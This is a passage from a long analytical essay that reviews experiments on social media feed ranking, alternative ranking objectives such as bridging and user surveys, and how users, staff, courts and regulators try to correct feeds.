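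Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it could mislead because the long-term change has lasted, whereas the researchers last measured warmth the day after the trial, and the effects on anger and sadness did not appear in the final survey. The estimates are also imprecise. The confidence interval for the group with fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate.

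A 23 percent increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91 percent decrease, which is puzzling. The intervals are wide, so chance could explain it. Another possible explanation is that the added posts all came from the participant's own political side, while the removed posts came from both. An ally's post about how dangerous the other party is may lower warmth toward that party more than an insult from an opponent does.

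### Why the results differ

Switching feed algorithms changes many things at once, and the effects of those changes may cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less incivility, which might have made people warmer towards the other party, but more untrustworthy content, which might have made them colder. Moving only hostile posts within a feed avoids this problem, and also changes exposure to those posts far more than switching algorithms is likely to.

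Suppose a chronological feed contained 30 percent fewer hostile posts than the algorithmic one and did not differ in any other way that mattered. If the effect were proportional to Piccardi and colleagues' result, people would become about 0.7 degrees warmer towards the other party. With a standard deviation of 20 degrees, that is 0.035 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need about 6,500 people in each group for this effect to reach twice its standard error, though asking people the same question beforehand would reduce that number.

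Piccardi and colleagues also studied people who saw much more politics. They recruited only X users whose feeds were at least 5 percent political, and on average 32 percent of the posts these people saw were about politics or social issues, compared with a median of about 7 percent on Facebook. They also measured a narrower outcome, warmth towards the other party, while Gauthier and colleagues combined partisanship and affective polarization in a single index, which could hide a small change in either.

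It is less surprising that X's algorithm changed opinions on Ukraine but not partisanship. Many people have supported the same party for decades but may have thought little about Zelensky before seeing posts about him. People can also adopt their party's position on an issue without liking the other party any less.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller platform that lets outsiders supply their own ranking algorithms. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Compared with a chronological feed, one that ranked posts by predicted engagement raised exposure to moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and up to nearly 80 percent after it. Users came to see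 the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, but did not significantly change how they posted, liked or shared. Exploratory tests in the paper itself, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, found no detectable increase in how extreme users' views on issues were. Engagement ranking may therefore change how hostile people think others are before it changes their own hostility, if it ever does.

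The null result on Bluesky is also weak evidence that there was no effect, because the trial was small. Before the experiment began, a referee warned in the paper's peer review file that the planned sample could detect effects as small as about 0.10 standard deviations, while an earlier experiment with 17,635 people had found effects on affective polarization of 0.03 to 0.06. A six-month trial of alternative rankings, described in the next section, found an average effect of 0.03.

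### What short trials cannot detect

Even the largest trials can miss changes that matter politically. Nyhan and colleagues designed their experiment to detect shifts in vote choice as small as 1.6 percentage points, but a much smaller shift could decide a close election. If one user in a hundred moved by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations, about half the smallest change in affective polarization that the experiment could detect.

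None of these trials lasted longer than a few months, and most participants had been using the platforms for years. If Facebook had already polarized people by 2020, three months with a different feed might not have reversed it. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of their treatment depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, but they acknowledge that their design cannot capture effects that build up over years. Gauthier and colleagues' result makes this concern more serious because it suggests that the effects of first using an algorithm can continue after it is turned off. It may also explain why quitting a platform can affect people's politics when turning off its algorithm does not, since people who quit also stop seeing the accounts they follow. A 2018 experiment, for example, found that leaving Facebook reduced political polarization.

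Comparing users with different feeds cannot reveal a decline in the posts available to all of them. It also misses effects on people who never use the platform. Suppose engagement ranking rewards politicians for insulting their opponents, and they start doing it on television as well. Everyone in the country, with or without an account, becomes five degrees colder towards the other party. A trial would measure an effect of zero, because users with and without the algorithm would have changed by the same amount.

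Researchers can look for such effects by comparing places that gained access to the internet or to a platform at different times. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of internet access and social media as substantial evidence of harm. But like the studies of mental health, these comparisons cannot isolate the algorithm's effect.

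## What happens when the ranking objective is changed

Most of the political experiments compared an algorithmic feed with a chronological one. But a company that dislikes the effects of its ranking can keep ranking and change what the score rewards. In simplified form, the main proposals add terms to the weighted sum of predicted actions:

score = predicted engagement + a × predicted survey answer + b × bridging score + c × fit with chosen values − d × predicted harm

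When a, b, c and d are all zero, this is an ordinary engagement feed. Each new term has to be based on something a company can measure, so each might turn out to be another proxy.

### Predicting what users would say

Other platforms, like Facebook and YouTube, survey a random sample of users and predict everyone else's answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop for specialists from seven large platforms and several research institutions. Five of the seven platforms used such surveys. Random surveys have a clear advantage over clicks because they also reach people who seldom click. But one platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained only about 4 percent of the variation. Predictions that weak can improve a ranking on average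 but still be wrong about many individual posts.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports the results of using viewer surveys to help rank Facebook's short videos. Meta asks some viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. A small model then estimates the chance that each user would rate a video favourably, largely from the engagement predictions that the main ranker already makes. Videos with a high estimate get a modest boost in the ranking. Viewers agreed with 48.3 percent of the matches identified by Meta's older rules and 63.2 percent of those identified by the new model. In a live test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

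Users and the company both gained, as one would expect from the argument from dependence. But the question is narrow, since a video can match someone's interests without being worth their time.

Companies also choose survey questions for their effect on the business. In *Retentive Relevance*, a paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) collected 63,708 answers to a question about how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They recommend the question because the answers predict next-day return better than likes or other surveys do. In a 14-day live test, ranking with predicted answers improved both engagement and retention. But a person who can't resist an app may honestly answer "very likely". In the earlier model of a user with impulsive and reflective sides, coming back shows only that she expects a visit to leave her no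 worse off.

Small changes in the wording of survey questions also matter. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people asked whether a post makes them angry often answer differently from people asked whether it would make others angry, and it is hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. Some survey predictions are associated with higher long-term retention and others are not. If companies keep only those that are, published results will make listening to users look more profitable than it is.

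### Rewarding approval from both sides

Bridging ranking favours items approved by people who usually disagree. One simple version scores a post separately for each group and keeps the lower score. Suppose Republicans and Democrats rate three posts from 1 to 5.

| Post | Republicans | Democrats | Average | Bridging score (the lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a Democratic senator | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
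| Report on a new rural clinic | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Invented story about a heroic dog | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Ranking by the average of the two parties' scores puts the attack above the clinic, and ranking by the lower of the two scores reverses them. The dog comes first either way because both parties approve of it, which they can do even if it is false.

The method has some support from practice. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal Facebook study in which comments that engaged a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that engaged a uniform one. X uses a related rule in Community Notes to decide which user-written corrections to display.

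### Chosen values and penalties

The tool that re-ranks feeds by Schwartz's values lets each user set the weights. A publisher can also impose its own. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, start from a news recommender's estimate of how likely a reader is to choose each article, and multiply it by

target share of the article's category / current share of that category

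If crime makes up 30 percent of recommendations and the editor wants 15, the software halves every crime article's probability and then rescales the list. Kruse and colleagues tried this on records from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. The recommender predicted clicks slightly better than before when the target was the mix of categories in lists that editors had compiled, but generally worse when the target was equal shares for every category. The test used past clicks, so it can't show how readers would respond to the new mix, and the values in question were the editors' rather than the readers'.

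Platforms also penalize posts that a model classifies as likely clickbait or abuse. Removing a reward can have a similar effect. In 2021, for example, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

Penalties tend to reduce engagement at first but may increase it in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues cite two cases. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's after three months. When Facebook removed many of its quality terms for a random group of users, they saw about 0.4 percent more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. Companies typically run launch tests for one or two weeks, which would have favoured the wrong choice in both cases.

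Writers with long experience of platforms argue in Lawfare that companies can't focus on engagement alone if they want to last. These cases support that argument, but they don't show that companies can do without engagement predictions. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed starting in 2016, and those users saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

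*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings on three platforms at once. Expert judges chose three from a competition for algorithms that might benefit society. The organizers added two of their own, which used a Google text classifier and had some Google funding.

From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X had a browser extension that sent roughly the first 50 posts of each feed to the researchers' server. The server returned the posts unchanged to a control group and applied one of five rankers for everyone else:

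- **Uprank Bridging** reordered posts and comments by the average of six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** used the same average, then subtracted half the average for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and moral outrage, and half the average for toxicity, such as insults and threats.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied expectations about the parties, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
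- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts on political and social issues with others that a language model rated at least 3 out of 5 for both the average Republican and the average Democrat.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to the user's interests, up to 15 percent of the feed.

The table shows effects relative to the control group. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

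| Ranker | Affective polarization | Quality of experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
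| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations overall, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues equate this with two and a half years of the long-term rise in polarization. But the confidence interval for the change in the warmth gap just includes zero, so the evidence is firmer for the whole index, which also measures how comfortable people are with having friends in each party. About half of the change seems to have come from people feeling less warm towards their own party. Piccardi's ten-day trial on X found a change of similar size in warmth towards the other party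 alone.

Well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence and knowledge of the news did not change. Even Add News did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, on an index that asked whether they had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen content they thought bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers accounted for most of the decline. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the project's lead suggests that news about the other side may be a bit depressing even when it reduces hostility, and says the team had no real chance to test the rankers on users first. The ranker that reduced polarization most also received the worst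 reports, although the trial was too small to separate the rankers reliably.

The rankers' effect on time spent varied by platform. Participants averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook in the desktop browser, three on X and just under two on Reddit. By the published totals, Facebook lost roughly 7 percent of that time and Reddit 11 percent, while X gained 11 percent.

The published totals for time also need care because they almost match the combined results for the two Uprank rankers. A simple average of all five rankers gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit. The difference probably arises because the other three rankers started about a month later, and the statistical model compares treated users only with control users on the same timetable.

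The two Uprank rankers gave no weight to predicted engagement when they reordered the posts X had selected, yet people who had the version with penalties spent about 16 percent longer on X. They also liked, shared and replied more, so they were not just scrolling further to find something worth reading. X's own order evidently did not maximize desktop use. Diverse Approval, the closest of the five rankers to strict bridging ranking, cut time on X by about 17 percent and had no clear effect on polarization. It relied on a language model's predictions of what each party would value, and the researchers did not systematically check those predictions against real partisans.

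### What a browser extension cannot alter

The extension worked only in a desktop browser, so participants' phones went on showing the ordinary feed. It did not change advertisements, photos and videos without text, or posts beyond the first batch. It also did not change the platforms' own objectives, so, as in the Chinese sleep campaign, the underlying recommender could keep learning from whatever people did with the altered feed.

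It also could not change what anyone else saw or wrote. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker for everybody, because users who became less polarized would share less polarizing material and writers would adapt to the new ranking. Both are plausible, but writers might also learn to satisfy the ranker without becoming more constructive.

### Consensus and accuracy

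A ranking that increases agreement may lead people to agree on something false. A study led from Copenhagen and published in 2026 tested consensus and accuracy separately. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version, *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024).

First, 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts on each topic and stated their beliefs again. The researchers chose the posts in one of five ways:

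- at random;
- by total votes, up or down (plain engagement);
- by upvotes from the reader's own political side (personalized engagement);
- by how evenly upvotes were split between liberals and conservatives (bridging);
- by upvotes from the other side plus abstentions from the reader's own (which they call intelligence-based ranking, and which is meant to surface inconvenient facts).

The researchers compared two feeds by repeatedly drawing a group of 100 readers from each and counting how often one group's beliefs had improved more than the other's. A figure of 50 percent would mean no difference.

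| Compared with | Bridging feed produced more consensus | Intelligence-based feed produced more accurate group forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% |
| Plain engagement | 38% | 17% |
| Random order | 35% | 67% |
| The other new feed | 33% | 57% |

Personalized engagement did worst on both measures, although its readers upvoted the posts most and found them the most insightful. This is good evidence, though from a small experiment, that people's approval of a feed can be a poor guide to its effect on their beliefs.

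The case for the alternatives is much weaker. Bridging produced less consensus than showing posts at random. Plain engagement ranking produced the most accurate forecasts, though readers found its posts the least civil. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, Burton says the intelligence-based feed improved accuracy compared with random and engagement-based ranking. In the 2024 figures, the improvement over engagement-based ranking holds only for the personalized kind. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) more cautiously reports "partial support" for both new feeds and says their effects varied by topic. Partial support is a low bar, since a feed only had to beat any one of its four rivals more than 51 percent of the time.

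Bridging may have done poorly partly because its formula rewards balance over total support. A post with ten upvotes from each side outranks one with 100 from liberals and 90 from conservatives, even though far more people on both sides liked the second. The sample also limits the result. Each feed had only about 200 readers, so the groups of 100 overlapped heavily and the percentages describe these particular people. Two of the three forecasts also turned out false, so a feed that only made its readers more doubtful could have looked accurate.

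### How publishers might game the new scores

A new ranking score only needs to be harder to exploit than engagement, which publishers already game. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that people based mainly in Kosovo and North Macedonia ran many of Facebook's most popular pages for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans, and mostly reposted material that had done well elsewhere.

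Random surveys are fairly hard to manipulate directly because a publisher can't choose who answers. But the ranking uses predicted answers, which Meta's model bases partly on expected likes and viewing time. A publisher who is good at attracting likes may therefore also raise the predicted answers.

Accounts that pose as members of the other side can manipulate bridging scores based on real votes, though a convincing impostor needs a long record of voting like them. A language model's score is easier to game, since an author could run drafts through a similar model until both parties' ratings passed the threshold. Text classifiers have the same weakness. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had used it, authors could have raised their scores by padding their comments. To score well on the classifiers they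 kept, an author might begin an attack with a personal story and a few respectful words.

Editors' targets can be met by relabelling content, such as filing celebrity gossip under news. Add News avoids most of these tricks by using a fixed list of outlets. But this gives the two organizations whose ratings determined the list a great deal of influence, and an outlet can lower its standards after joining the list.

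Once a measure enters the score, the ranker optimizes for it and publishers have a reason to raise it, so it becomes less useful for checking whether the feed has improved. A company could write some survey questions, never train the ranker on the answers, and put them to a random sample of users several months after each change. If predicted satisfaction kept rising while those answers stayed flat, the new objective would have begun to fail in the same way as the old one.

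## Who can correct the feed

A survey can show that a ranking objective is failing, but somebody then has to change the objective. Users, employees, outside researchers, courts and regulators all have some influence over a feed. They differ in what they can see, what they can change and how long a change takes.

### Users

A user sees her own feed but not what the ranking left out, so she has little to compare it with. She can miss even a large change, as Tech Policy Press points out about the experiment on hostile posts.

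When a user does notice something she dislikes, the quickest remedy is usually a "not interested" button. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts to test YouTube's button against other methods. Each account watched 40 videos on one subject, such as antitheism or right-wing politics, which increased that subject's share of its homepage. The account then repeatedly used one method to try to remove the subject. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. No method significantly reduced the unwanted recommendations shown beside a playing video.

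The same button seems to work much less well for real people than for automated accounts. In a 2022 study for the Mozilla Foundation, Ricks and McCrosky gave more than 20,000 YouTube users a browser extension for rejecting videos. "Not interested" prevented only about 11 percent of similar recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent. The two studies defined unwanted videos differently, which may explain part of the gap. The automated accounts also pressed the button at every opportunity and watched nothing more on the subject, while people often go back to things they have rejected.

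Many people never press the button. In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44 percent did not know it existed. Of those who knew about it, 83 percent had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or a little under half of the whole sample.

TikTok puts its "Not Interested" button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video. To test the button, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, trained accounts to receive videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account's viewing history onto new accounts, so that accounts with the same past could behave differently. Some copies skipped those videos for the next 200 items in the feed, while others marked them "Not Interested". Both methods reduced the unwanted subject, and the button usually reduced it more.

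In the last stage, some of the accounts went back to watching the subject, and many of their feeds filled up with it again. The researchers call this a relapse. It was more common for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. This is partly what a responsive feed should do, since someone who starts watching cooking videos again may well want them. But rejecting dieting videos gives little lasting protection to a person trying to stay away from them. If she watches a few in a weak moment, the software may treat that as a change of mind.

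On X, tapping "not interested" helps only by changing later predictions because, as Mick explains, the penalty is not applied to each tap. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high penalty in Twitter's 2023 code because it let people teach the algorithm what they did not want, though the Institute thought more explicit controls would be far better. None of these buttons changes the objective, so if the woman with the video app rejects enough quarrels between chefs, the software may switch to quarrels between gardeners that hold her attention just as well.

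A user can leave the platform, but if her friends stay, leaving may make her worse off. Switching to a chronological feed is easier, although in an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, it did not reverse the political effects of X's algorithm.

### Facebook's staff and the 2018 reweighting

Employees can see the weights, the test results and the behaviour of millions of users. Their ability to act on this knowledge depends on their managers, as a change at Facebook shows.

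In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over passive reading and watching. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Much of what outsiders know about the effects of this change comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021.

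The *Wall Street Journal* reported from these documents in September 2021 that the company was also motivated by a fall in likes, comments and reshares during 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and thirty for a significant comment. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how closely the people involved were connected. A post that started an argument between friends could therefore score very highly.

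Facebook received warnings from outside and inside the company. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that the feed was rewarding divisive posts. European political parties told Facebook's researchers that they had made their posts more negative in response to the feed. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 percent. Facebook's own data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

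These documents are good evidence that the company knew of the complaints, but weaker evidence that the new weights caused the problem. The Polish figure was a party's estimate of its own conduct, with no comparison group.

The history of the angry-face reaction is a better test. The *Washington Post* reported in October 2021, also from internal documents, that Facebook began in 2017 to give every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. An employee warned early on that favouring posts that made people angry might invite spam and abuse. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

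| Date | Weight of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

After the last cut, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. The company had spent years weighing the risk that activity would fall.

Facebook's model gave extra credit to posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Tests showed that removing the credit reduced false content about politics and health, and Facebook removed it for those subjects in spring 2020. Staff then proposed removing it more widely. According to an internal account of a meeting about the proposal, Zuckerberg did not want to do this if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction metric. In August 2021, more than three and a half years after the original announcement, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight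 to predicted comments and shares for political posts.

Facebook disputes the conclusion that it put profit ahead of users. In an October 2021 post, Zuckerberg argued that the 2018 change had replaced viral videos with posts from friends even though the company knew this would reduce the time people spent on Facebook. He added that advertisers do not want to appear beside angry content. Facebook also said that political divisions in the United States had been growing since long before it existed. Zuckerberg's first point has some force, because the company did accept a loss of viewing time. But it did so to increase interactions, and the later dispute was over whether to give up some interactions too.

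Facebook's emergency measures around the 2020 election show that it could change the feed quickly when its leaders wanted to, so the delay was not due to technical limits either.

Research on human oversight often examines whether overseers make good judgments. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people overseeing algorithmic decisions acted correctly only about half the time, mainly because they put their organization's goals ahead of principles of responsible AI. That study concerned discrimination and may not apply directly to feeds. At Facebook, several employees correctly identified a problem and proposed a remedy that worked in tests, but they lacked the authority to apply it.

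Staff also notice some harms sooner than others because companies spread their attention unevenly. Kennedy and colleagues describe a review of Meta's effects in Israel and Palestine, which found that the company detected potentially violating posts at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. This was probably because Meta had built a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

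### Outside researchers

Researchers outside the companies have no power over the ranking, and much of their work is finding out what it does. X ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers and journalists used to track popular posts. Browser extensions, which need no permission from the platform, now partly replace that access, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that journalists and public bodies could use them for audits too.

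Extensions can show what a feed does, but usually not why. Source code might explain why, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how far it does in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. They examined X's September 2025 release, about 615,000 lines long, and traced each decision in the finished feed back through the code to whatever produced it. In 13 places they could trace no further because they reached something X had not published, such as a ranking model or a list of favoured videos. The release contained 30 ranking weights, but all were set to zero as placeholders.

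X's code release often showed which signals the system used but not their effect. In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers no longer ran, but the ranking model still received each author's checkmark status, and Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether paying still increased an author's audience. X's language model Grok could also label posts as "spam" or "low quality", but the release did not define either term.

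X's published code included files left over from 2023. They contained 36 references to settings that no longer existed in the release, including some for filtering out posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who did not check whether anything still used those files might have accused X of practices it had abandoned. Outsiders also can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

X has since published much more. PPC Land (2026) quotes Musk promising in January to release the code every four weeks with notes on the changes, and X's August release included the actual weights. By late November, Mick was reporting week-to-week differences. He found, for example, that X had built but left switched off a 70 percent penalty for strangers' posts with unusually many reposts or link clicks. Cheap AI assistance has made the code much easier to read, but it cannot supply the test results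 that would explain such a choice.

Europe's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to non-public data they need to study systemic risks on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bekavac and Mayer think this right might extend to source code, though the law does not mention it. They propose using the gaps they found as a list of what to request.

Even a finding that a company accepts can be hard to follow up. When Epstein's study of X appeared in August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that X had already dealt with the problem by boosting friends' posts. 404 Media reported that he dated the boost to July, so it was not a response to the study's publication. If the study's explanation is right, X had been showing users extra ragebait since at least October 2024, 21 months before the change.

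Nobody appears to have published an independent check of Bier's claim that ragebait then fell by an order of magnitude. X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment. Bonk wrote that his own feed did not match the claim, but that is one person's impression. The published code gives some reason to doubt the claim. It raises the scores of posts by people who follow each other and leaves the score of a stranger's ragebait unchanged, so the boost can directly reduce ragebait only by moving other posts above it. If ten of the 35 posts in a user's feed were ragebait, friends' posts would have to displace nine of them, which is conceivable for a user with hundreds of friends who post often on X but hardly for a user with three friends there.

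Researchers could repeat the 2024 measurements on new volunteers to see whether the feed had improved. But X itself would have to run a randomized test to separate the effect of the July change from the effects of everything else it had altered in the meantime.

### Courts and governments

Courts can force a company to hand over internal documents and to pay for harm. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from being treated as the publisher of what their users post, so plaintiffs have directed their claims at the product's design. In 2023, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the protection covers algorithmic recommendations.

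In March 2026, two juries found against Meta within two days, first in New Mexico and then in Los Angeles (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and its co-defendant YouTube had designed addictive services, and held both liable for damage to one young woman's health. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed, and YouTube followed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

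The verdict concerns one person, and an appeal court could still reverse it. Other plaintiffs' claims remain allegations. The verdict was also about the services' design, of which ranking is only one part, so it does not establish how much harm the recommender did.

Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts the award at $6 million, which is about 19 minutes of Meta's 2024 revenue. Damages do not oblige either company to change its feed, so the pressure to do so comes from the thousands of similar claims. If 2,000 of them each produced an award of this size, the total would be $12 billion, and changing the design would look inexpensive by comparison.

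Not all of Meta's critics welcomed the outcome. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company that put growth ahead of safety, but warns those celebrating to understand what they are cheering for. More generally, sites use ranking to decide which speech to show, so a company that fears lawsuits over its ranking might bury lawful posts that some users need, such as frank accounts of recovering from an eating disorder.

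European regulators can act before anyone proves that a particular person was harmed. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their recommender systems create, explain the main ranking criteria, and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The European Commission can demand explanations of how a system works and fine platforms up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

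In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, for three breaches that did not concern ranking. Bekavac and Mayer list them as the deceptive design of the paid checkmark, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened the case two years earlier. If X updated its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, as Musk said in 2023, it would have made at least 365 updates in those two years. In January 2026 the Commission widened its separate inquiry into X's recommender to cover the move to a system based on Grok.

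The Commission addressed engagement-driven design more directly in its TikTok case. In February 2026, two years after opening proceedings, it issued preliminary findings that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalized recommender made the app addictive, and that TikTok had not adequately assessed the risks. It suggested that TikTok might have to change its basic design, including the recommender. TikTok called the findings false. Preliminary findings are formal allegations that a company can contest before the Commission decides. A similar investigation of Facebook and Instagram began in May 2024.

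Courts can act faster on a narrower claim. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, which had complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one. The court gave Meta two weeks to make the apps keep the user's choice, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. Meta said it would appeal. Because the order protected a choice users had already made, the judge did not have to decide what a good ranking would be.

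Age limits also avoid that question. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The government said in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure measures compliance and gives little indication of how many teenagers opened new accounts or whether they were better off. The law also leaves the feed unchanged for everyone still allowed to use it.

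A 2024 California law regulates the feed itself by barring companies from giving minors a feed based on their personal data unless a parent consents. In September 2025 a federal appeals court allowed most of the law to stand while the industry's challenge continued. From January 2027, the law as passed also requires companies to make reasonable efforts to establish users' ages. Restricting the feed comes closer to correcting the recommender than banning accounts does, although a parent's consent restores the original objective.

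### Where control lies

People throughout the system influenced the feed, but only the few who could change its objective effectively controlled it. Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of Meta's votes, could have removed the ranking credit for long chains of reshares in 2020 by agreeing to his staff's proposal. Users, researchers and most employees could only try to persuade him. Regulators and courts can overrule someone in his position, but they have mostly taken years to do so and have rarely addressed the ranking score.

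The corrections that went through quickly tended to do the company little harm or to serve one of its other aims. Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero when it found that this did not reduce activity, and restricted the reshare fix when the fix threatened the interaction metric. The clearest exceptions, such as the Dutch order and the Australian age limit, came from outside the company and did not change the ranking objective.

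## Does the case refute the integration claim?

Users are the people most closely bound up with a feed, yet they have little power over what it optimizes. That is awkward for the integration claim, which expects such closeness to make machines serve people. The argument against the claim has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Feeds are closely integrated with people.
2. Feeds optimize against some human interests.
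3. Close integration is therefore not enough to make a machine's optimization benign.

Advocates of merging can hardly deny the first premise, since Altman counted feeds as part of the merge. The second premise means that the system makes some changes that raise the ranking score even though they make users worse off by their own considered judgment, not that its goal is to hurt anyone. Twitter's ranking, for example, favoured political tweets that its users wanted less than the newest ones.

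If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, because one counterexample disproves a guarantee. But hardly anybody defends that guarantee, and Kurzweil, Altman and Agüera y Arcas all hedge. The more interesting question is what feeds show about a tendency. One counterexample can't settle that, just as one plane crash doesn't show whether flying is safer than driving.

Suppose one person believes that 90 percent of closely integrated machines serve their users well, and another believes that only 50 percent do. A machine that serves its users badly is five times as likely on the second view (50 percent against 10), so someone who thought the two views equally likely should favour the second by five to one after seeing one machine fail. If the first person had claimed only 70 percent, the odds would be five to three. One failure is therefore stronger evidence against a claim when the claimed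 success rate is higher.

Even this calculation overstates the critics' case, because it treats feeds as a randomly chosen example, when people write about them because something went wrong. Hearing aids, spelling checkers and navigation apps are also closely integrated with their users, and few people want to give them up. Facebook, TikTok and X provide less evidence than three independent failures would, since their business models and ranking methods are similar.

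The integration claim is also a causal claim that closeness itself makes machines serve people better, so the best test would vary only closeness. The trials that made TikTok's feed less personal nearly did this. They suggest that closeness increases people's enjoyment but somewhat reduces their self-control. Although the trials were short, they are more direct evidence about the tendency than any single counterexample.

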